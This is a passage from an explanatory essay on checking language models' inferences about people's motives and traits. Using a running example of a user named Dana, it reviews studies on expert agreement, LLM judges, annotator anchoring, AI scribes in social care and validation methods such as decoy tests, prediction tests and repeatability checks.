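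One expert, who chose the model's codes 20 times out of 23, accounts for most of that lead. The other three chose them 38 times out of 72, or 53%. On the 23 passages that all four judged, two experts picked at random would agree 57% of the time, compared with 53% by chance (a kappa of about 0.07). The study shows that models can write codes that experts find acceptable, but it gives little reason to think that experts share a standard for which codes are better.

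The experts then rated 24 further sets of model-written codes from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The models scored highest for explaining why they had selected a passage (3.21 on average) and lowest for balancing semantic and latent meaning (2.59). Martinez Montes and colleagues conclude that models struggle with latent interpretation. That may be true, but the low score is partly due to their prompt, which told the models to take a semantic approach.

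The explanations scored highly, but some experts commented that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was, or introduce assumptions that the interview didn't support. A reviewer who reads "Dana is a perfectionist because she holds herself to a higher standard than her manager does" may find it more convincing than the label "perfectionist" alone, even though the explanation adds another unsupported claim.

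Expertise can help a reviewer notice what is in the text. Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, compared how a disability researcher and Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant designed to support them. The two analyses grouped passages into themes only slightly more alike than chance would predict, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping.

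One student worried that robots might have unintended biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The researcher's code was "Concern over ableism and other biases", and the model's was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination". This pair scored the highest of all on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but the model's code left out "ableism", the student's word for prejudice against disabled people, even though the study was about disabled students. The researcher had no extra evidence about this student but knew that "ableism" was the word that mattered.

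Other disagreements are harder to settle. Another student described the robot listening "like as a sounding board" and wished it would help with an essay. The researcher coded this as feeling listened to, while the model coded it as the robot's usefulness for practical tasks. Markelius and colleagues think the model's code erased the student's main concern. But the student mentioned both, and each code leaves one out. Someone would have to ask the student which mattered more.

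### When a model judges interpretations

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second model grade the first one's interpretations. Han, Shin and colleagues tested such a judge in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. For each of 712 excerpts, five models each wrote one sentence about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, graded all the sentences, and trained people rated 60 of them with the full transcript available.

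The judge ranked the five models in roughly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.60, but with only five models that could easily arise by chance. The judge was also little use for telling individual sentences apart, since it gave 59 of the 60 the top mark for coherence. Its marks for faithfulness to the source varied more, but sometimes differed sharply from people's overall ratings. These are some of the largest differences, on a scale from 1 to 5.

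| The speaker's words (excerpt) | The model's interpretation, in brief | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | An unreliable system frustrated the speaker | 4.22 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker has extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

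In the first two cases, the judge objected that the model had gone beyond the speaker's words. This is too strict for the first, since "oh my god" is a normal way to express astonishment. The objection is more reasonable for the second, where a teacher reports a mixed result and the model adds that the teacher was frustrated. People with the whole transcript may have had good reason to accept that, but the researchers did not ask the teacher. The judge wasn't consistently strict, since in the third case it gave full marks to an interpretation that people found weak.

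Part of the gap arises because people rated accuracy, nuance and coherence together, while the judge's score covered only faithfulness. If a developer used this judge to screen claims about Dana, it might reject a fair reading of her tone and accept an invented detail on the right topic.

### Agreement and accuracy

Individual people were not very consistent in this study either. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single rater, where 1 is a perfect match. Han and colleagues therefore averaged three raters' scores. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability:

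k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With *r* = 0.545 and three raters, the estimated reliability of the average score is 1.635 / 2.09 = 0.78. Averaging makes the scores more repeatable because it reduces the effect of each rater's quirks, but it preserves any mistake that all the raters share.

Two reviewers might make the same mistake of accepting the claim that Dana is a perfectionist because both associate late-night rewriting with perfectionism. Suppose they review the same claim about 100 people, 50 of whom mention working on something late at night. If both reviewers accept the claim for those 50 and reject it for the rest, they agree every time, so Cohen's kappa is 1.

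Now suppose late-night work has nothing to do with perfectionism, and 20 people in each group of 50 are perfectionists. The reviewers are right about 20 of the people they accept as perfectionists and 30 of those they reject, or 50 out of 100, which is no better than chance. A language model used as a third reviewer might well share the stereotype and agree with them.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a claim that is either true or false, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of claims, their error rates must average at least 10%. High agreement lowers this minimum but doesn't set a maximum error rate. This also applies to the agreement figures for FECT and MirageBench.

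### Reviewing a suggestion

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the reviewers have all seen the model's answer first. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. An annotator who reads only Dana's message might explain it by a wrong figure, a demanding client or a dislike of loose ends. One who also sees the label "perfectionist" may only check whether that label fits, which it does. Automation bias can have the same effect, but only if the reviewer knows or assumes that a machine suggested the label.

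In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much suggestions change people's labels. Their preregistered experiment involved 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could choose from 20 labels, some of which named motives, such as not wanting to get the virus. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it.

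Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's labels as plain suggestions, as suggestions marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. These annotators could ignore the labels.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28% to 38% |
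| GPT-4's accuracy (F1), measured against people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts with the motive "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also applied, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its measured accuracy rose by 0.32 because the people who made the answer key had seen its labels. The measured accuracy of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, rose about as much when people reviewed its suggestions, from 0.44 to 0.79.

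The change in the motive label matters most for claims about people. A researcher using the unaided labels would conclude that hardly anyone in these conversations based the decision on data. With the suggestions, that motive appeared almost five times as often in labels of the same conversations.

The new labels could be better. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may draw attention to a motive that is in the text. The researchers can't tell from the experiment whether the labels improved, because they had no independent account of why the participants made their decisions. But even if the suggestions did improve the labels, a developer can't use those labels to measure the accuracy of the model that made the suggestions.

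Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Annotators failed about 12% of the basic comprehension checks, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators spent 54 seconds on an excerpt unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers.

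Marking the suggestions as AI-generated made little difference, which points to anchoring more than to deference to a machine. But people who saw unmarked suggestions may have guessed that they came from AI. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would resist the suggestions better than crowdworkers. They suggest that showing alternative labels or the model's confidence might weaken the effect. For Dana's message, that could mean showing "perfectionist" next to "found an error" and "received new data", so that the reviewer can choose between them.

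### Checking AI-written records in social care

Social workers in the UK now check AI-written text about people as part of their job. AI tools transcribe meetings and can also summarise them, and 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), by Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, describes interviews with social workers and other staff in 17 local authorities.

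The social workers were enthusiastic, mainly because the tools saved them time. They took full responsibility for the output but had no common standard for checking it, and some spent a few minutes on a document while others spent hours. The errors they caught ranged from gibberish in place of names to false reports that someone had thought about suicide. Parker doesn't give an error rate, and interviews can only reveal errors that somebody noticed.

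A social worker who attended the meeting is better placed than most outside reviewers because, like the annotators with video, they have evidence that isn't in the document. They can remember that nobody mentioned suicide. A colleague who takes over the case a year later may have only the record, and so may a court. Parker warns of legal consequences if faulty evidence reaches court. Later readers will therefore find it much harder to spot an error that the first reviewer missed.

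Having attended the meeting also does little to help a reviewer notice a bias in emphasis. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* describes research led by Sam Rickman at the London School of Economics on models that summarise case notes. Descriptions of men were significantly more likely than those of women to contain words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". The models were more likely to omit women's needs, or describe them in less serious terms, than similar needs in men.

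Parker likewise thinks a slight but persistent gender bias would be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy. Someone checking one woman's summary might find every sentence true. They would have to compare her summary with that of a man with the same needs to see the bias.

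## Tests that can show an interpretation to be wrong

Comparing two people's summaries can reveal a bias that nobody would notice in either one alone. Claims about motives and traits need a similar comparison, because Dana may accept a false claim that sounds right, and annotators may accept it because they share the model's stereotype. To show that the claim is wrong, someone has to look for evidence that would be different if it were false.

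### What a claim predicts

Psychologists face this problem whenever they measure something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such an attribute a construct and set out the standard approach in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). A measure has construct validity to the extent that its results fit what the theory of the construct predicts. For example, people who score high on an anxiety test should look more nervous during a stressful speech. Scores on the test should also correlate more strongly with scores on other anxiety tests than with scores on a vocabulary test. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (Wang, Zou and Jiang, 2025) applies the same idea to personalities that language models simulate, checking among other things whether the simulated scores predict behaviour.

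To test the claim that Dana fears her manager's judgement, a reviewer needs a rival explanation, such as that she has no particular fear of him and rewrites reports only to fix errors. The two explanations predict different behaviour in at least two situations.

| Situation | If she fears his judgement and rewrites because of it | If she is not afraid and only fixes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Her next appraisal is a week away | She puts off opening his messages | She opens them as usual |
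| She has finished two error-free reports, one for him and one for another team | She reworks his report more | She leaves both alone |

Given the facts about Dana, each explanation is probably right about one situation. She dreads his judgement, so she may well put off opening his messages. But she normally doesn't reopen finished work, so she would leave both reports alone. A reviewer who saw both results should keep the fear in her file but reject it as the reason for the rewriting.

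A failed prediction doesn't always refute the claim. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that the measure may be bad, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. If Dana opens her manager's messages at once, she may not be afraid of him, or she may check messages constantly when she is afraid, or he may have written only about the office party that week. Several failed predictions are stronger evidence against the claim than one. The reviewer should write the predictions down beforehand, because otherwise both avoiding the messages and rushing to open them could count as signs of fear.

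### Mixing in other people's descriptions

A person's agreement with a claim about them is weak evidence that the claim is true if they would also accept false ones. A decoy test estimates how often they accept false claims.

1. A model writes claims about each person in a group from that person's messages.
2. The researcher mixes each person's claims with decoys, which are claims the model wrote about other people in the group.
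3. Each person marks every claim true or false without knowing whom it was written about.
4. The researcher compares how often people accept their own claims and the decoys.

In this example with invented numbers, 20 people each judge ten claims about themselves and ten decoys. They accept 150 of the 200 claims about themselves (75%) and 110 of the 200 decoys (55%).

Some decoys will happen to be true of the person reading them. If 60 of the 200 are true, and people accept 90% of true claims, then 54 of the 110 acceptances are correct. The other 56 come from the 140 false decoys, so the false acceptance rate is 56 / 140 = 40%.

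This rate also gives an estimate of how many of the people's own claims were true. If the share of true claims is *t*, then:

0.90 × t + 0.40 × (1 − t) = 0.75

Solving this gives t = 0.70, so 140 of the 200 claims were true and 60 were false. People accepted 24 of the false claims and caught the other 36.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how many decoys are true by chance. If none were, the false acceptance rate would be 55%, and only 57% of the claims that aren't decoys would be true. Decoys may also be easier to reject than the model's real mistakes, because the model based those on the person's own words. For example, a decoy about a stranger's love of gardening might be easier to reject than "perfectionist", which fits Dana's late-night message. The researcher can make her decoys harder to reject by taking them from other people who wrote about working late.

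Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi (2024), in *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts*, ran a simpler version with 23 pupils at an American middle school. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each pupil's learning preferences from the paragraph the pupil had preferred in each of four pairs. The pupils then chose between this profile and its opposite without being told which was which, much as the adults in Yun and colleagues' study rated unlabelled personas.

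Pupils aged 11 to 13 may not know how they learn best, so a pupil who picks the opposite profile doesn't prove that their own profile is wrong. In another part of the experiment, GPT-4 rewrote science texts to suit the profiles of one group of pupils and the opposite profiles for another group. The first group tended to prefer the rewritten texts over generic ones more than the second group did (p = 0.059). The evidence is weak, but this test uses the pupils' reading preferences, so it doesn't depend on whether they recognised themselves in the profile.

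### Predicting withheld answers

In a prediction test, the researcher withholds some of a person's answers or behaviour from the model. The model writes its interpretation from the remaining material and uses it to predict what the researcher withheld. Accurate predictions alone are weak evidence for the interpretation, because many answers are easy to guess. The researcher therefore needs to compare them with predictions made without any interpretation, with an interpretation of somebody else, and from the most common answer in the group. Fell's test of agents on new scenarios lacked the comparison with an interpretation of somebody else.

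*Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison. A small language model summarised how each of 200 users had categorised news articles in the past, then predicted which of 15 categories the user would give a new article. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) set a harder task. A model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each, and each adult then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 read the interviews and predicted the answers.

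| Basis of the prediction | News categories | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 64.5% | 39.2% |
| Somebody else's description | 66.5% | – |
| The person's own description or interview | 74.5% to 75.5% | 40.0% |
| The most common answer | – | 40.7% |

The descriptions passed the test with news articles. A stranger's description gave a gain of two percentage points, so most of the ten-point gain came from having the right person's history. With the dilemmas, an hour-long interview gave GPT-5 almost no advantage. It got about ten of the 25 questions right with or without the interview.

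To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. People had mostly described their values and ways of coping in general terms. Knowing that someone values loyalty, for example, doesn't show what they will do when a friend and an employer both expect it.

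The interviews did contain information about personality. With two guesses per person, GPT-5 identified people's self-reported Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 popular personality categories, 33% of the time from the ten core questions and 54% of the time when it also read the follow-up questions. The categories are crude, but a model can apparently learn how people describe themselves without learning what they would choose.

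Better results on other questions don't contradict this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built from interviews with 1,000 people. The agents reproduced people's answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. To get this figure, researchers divided the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency when they retook the survey two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers and the agent matched 68%, the score would be 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%. The adjustment is fair because an agent shouldn't be expected to match someone better than they match themselves. But Hullman and colleagues warn that agreement with people in one setting doesn't guarantee agreement in another. Answers to an attitude survey may reveal little about how someone would resolve a dilemma.

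Passing a prediction test doesn't prove the stated motive either. The news summaries included tendencies, such as filing political stories under politics, that can predict a choice without explaining it. Suppose a note says that Dana will rewrite her monthly report the night before her manager presents it, because she fears his judgement. The prediction could be right five months in a row because new sales figures arrive that evening. Those results would be evidence that she rewrites the report on those nights, but they wouldn't favour fear over the new figures as the reason. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researcher would need a month when the figures came early, or one when somebody else presented the report.

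### Comparing inferences with other measures

A researcher can also compare an inference with a questionnaire, reports from people who know the person, or records of what they did. The researcher chooses the measure, decides beforehand what result would count against the inference, and then collects the data. For Dana, a questionnaire could measure how much she worries about other people's judgement, a colleague could say whether she avoids her manager, and the report's history could show what she changed. Each measure is incomplete. For example, a colleague sees her only at work, and the history shows the changed figure but not how she felt.

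Most research on what language models infer about people uses questionnaires about the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 1,000 people from their Facebook posts. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) did the same with newer models and 1,214 Italian users. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people about their daily lives and stressful experiences. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations between inferred and self-reported scores across the five traits.

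| Study | Model | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | GPT-4 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, averaged | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, given only instructions | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, trained on other participants | −0.14 to 0.72 |

The first three rows show weak agreement. A correlation of 0.23 means the inferred scores account for only about 5% of the variation in the questionnaire scores (0.23² = 0.053). Like GPT-5 mini, an assistant that calls Dana a perfectionist has usually not been trained on questionnaires from people like her.

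Training helped a great deal with some traits. After training on most of the participants' interviews and scores, GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the remaining people, but its correlation for openness was slightly negative. The high figures may partly reflect differences between groups. The participants included firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and their interview questions differed. A trained model could do fairly well by recognising the group and predicting its average score, without learning much about the individual.

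In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), Aidan Wright and colleagues got better results from models without special training. The models rated personality from streams of thought and daily video diaries, and their ratings matched people's questionnaires about as well as ratings by friends and family typically do, or better. People may reveal more when they speak freely than when they answer questions about a stressful event.

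A model's agreement with a person's questionnaire answers doesn't show that it understands them better than close family and friends do, though *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan's press release about the study, suggests that AI may. Vazire found that friends judged intelligence and creativity more accurately than people judged themselves. For traits like these, a model that agreed closely with someone's own answers could be less accurate than a friend who disagreed. The release also says the models predicted behaviour and daily emotions, which is a more independent test.

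### Why a questionnaire is an imperfect standard

A questionnaire records what people say about themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) lists some known problems: people get tired, give answers that make them look good, and can't easily show how their behaviour varies with the situation. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their models as predicting self-reported scores, not personality itself.

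Short questionnaires add random error. The one in the interview study has ten questions, two per trait. Researchers measure how well the answers about a trait go together with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means perfect consistency. In this sample, alpha ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Researchers can correct a correlation for this kind of error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √alpha

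In the Italian study, alpha for openness was 0.42 and the observed correlation was 0.20, so the corrected figure is 0.20 / √0.42 = 0.31. Across the five traits, the correction raised the correlations from 0.13–0.23 to 0.18–0.31, which is still weak. The formula corrects only for random error. If Dana sincerely but wrongly believes that she is a perfectionist, she will say so consistently, and her mistake will count as accurate measurement.

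### Repeatable scores

An easier check, which needs no outside measure, is to run the model again on the same text and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If it calls Dana a perfectionist in one run and easygoing in the next, neither label should go in her file.

Models often pass this check. Marengo and colleagues compared inferred scores across runs, models and years, and with self-reports. These are the ranges across the five traits.

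| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Repeated runs of GPT-4o | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with GPT-4o | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| Inferences from one year's posts with the next year's | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Inferences with the person's own questionnaire | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The models agreed with themselves and each other much more than with the people they described. The comparison can't show whether the posts contain a stable public image that differs from how people see themselves or the models share the same stereotypes. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same 518 interviews, reported that GPT-4.1 mini's conscientiousness scores were almost identical over three runs on a sample of 50 people, but their correlation with self-report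 across all participants was only 0.25. One participant described a week full of group activities and meetings with friends, and a model rated their extraversion 4.5 out of 5, while their self-reported score was 2. The model would probably give the same high rating every time it read about that week.

Feelings may be harder to score consistently than traits. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models score segments of customer calls four times each on measures such as emotion and engagement. Only 31 of 213 measures met the study's standard for repeatability in all three models. Averaging several runs made the scores more stable, but it can't correct an error the model makes every time.

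### Judging the rivals first

A rivals test has a reviewer compare explanations before learning which one the model preferred. For Dana's rewriting, it could go like this.

1. Someone writes several explanations in the same plain style: she found an error, she received new figures, she feared her manager's judgement, or she disliked her own prose. They add "the message doesn't show why".
2. The reviewer reads the message and the list in random order, with nothing to show which explanation came from the model.
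3. For each explanation, the reviewer notes what in the message fits it, what counts against it and how likely it seems.
4. The reviewer then sees the model's choice and its reasons.

If the reviewer has already chosen "the message doesn't show why", a confident entry about fear will look like an over-inference. Hiding the model's choice should also reduce anchoring. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, anchoring made crowdworkers adopt far more of GPT-4's labels.

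The audits by Su and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that knowing the answer affects what a reviewer finds. When Claude knew the participant's answer and GPT-5's prediction, it found evidence that distinguished between the options for 63% of a sample of correct predictions, but only 15% of wrong ones. In a separate audit, Claude saw only the interview and the question. GPT-5 was right 43% of the time where this blind audit found relevant evidence and 41% where it found none. Claude may therefore have found evidence for the correct predictions partly because it knew they were correct. The comparison isn't exact, because the blind audit accepted weaker evidence. The auditor was also a model, and people might behave differently.

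The test's main weakness is its list of explanations. If nobody thinks of the client who asked for changes, the reviewer can't choose that explanation. If the model writes the alternatives to its own interpretation, it may also make them less convincing. Like any review of the message alone, the test can't show which explanation is true.

### When no test is available

Most claims in an assistant's memory will never go through any of these tests. A reviewer who can't test a claim can still weaken it, list the alternatives or leave it out. The model's confidence is a poor guide to choosing among these options. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025) found that ChatGPT 4 had trouble recognising whether a text was suitable or representative enough to judge someone from. According to 360info, it often gave high confidence to estimates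 based on too little data.

Weakening a claim works best when it narrows the claim. "Dana may fear her manager's judgement" could apply to almost any employee, so it is hard to refute and not very useful. "Dana has rewritten this report more than once, most recently after her manager approved it" stays close to her message but no longer explains anything, so an assistant can't use it to decide whether she needs reassurance or a second check of the figures.

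Listing the alternatives keeps more information. If Dana's file lists the possibilities that she found an error, received new data or was worried about her manager, an assistant can offer help that suits several of them, such as comparing the two versions of the report. But the file is longer and the help is less decisive. Dana may also dislike seeing the worry about her manager in her file, even as one possibility among several.

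Leaving the claim out avoids acting on a guess, but loses guesses that happen to be true. Dana does fear her manager's judgement, and an assistant that knew this might help her prepare for her next appraisal. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how the system would use the claim. If acting on a true claim brings a benefit *b* and acting on a false one does harm *h*, using it pays on average only when:

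probability that the claim is true > h / (b + h)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Dana has the fear. In advice about whether to leave her job, a wrong guess might do three times as much harm as a right one would do good. The assistant should then use the guess only if its probability is above 3 / (1 + 3) = 75%, so it should not use this one. When the assistant offers to read an email before she sends it, a wrong guess might do only a fifth as much harm as a right one would do good. The threshold is then 0.2 / 1.2 = 17%, which 30% exceeds. These ratios are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. In the email case, the assistant can also offer to read the draft without storing anything about her fear.
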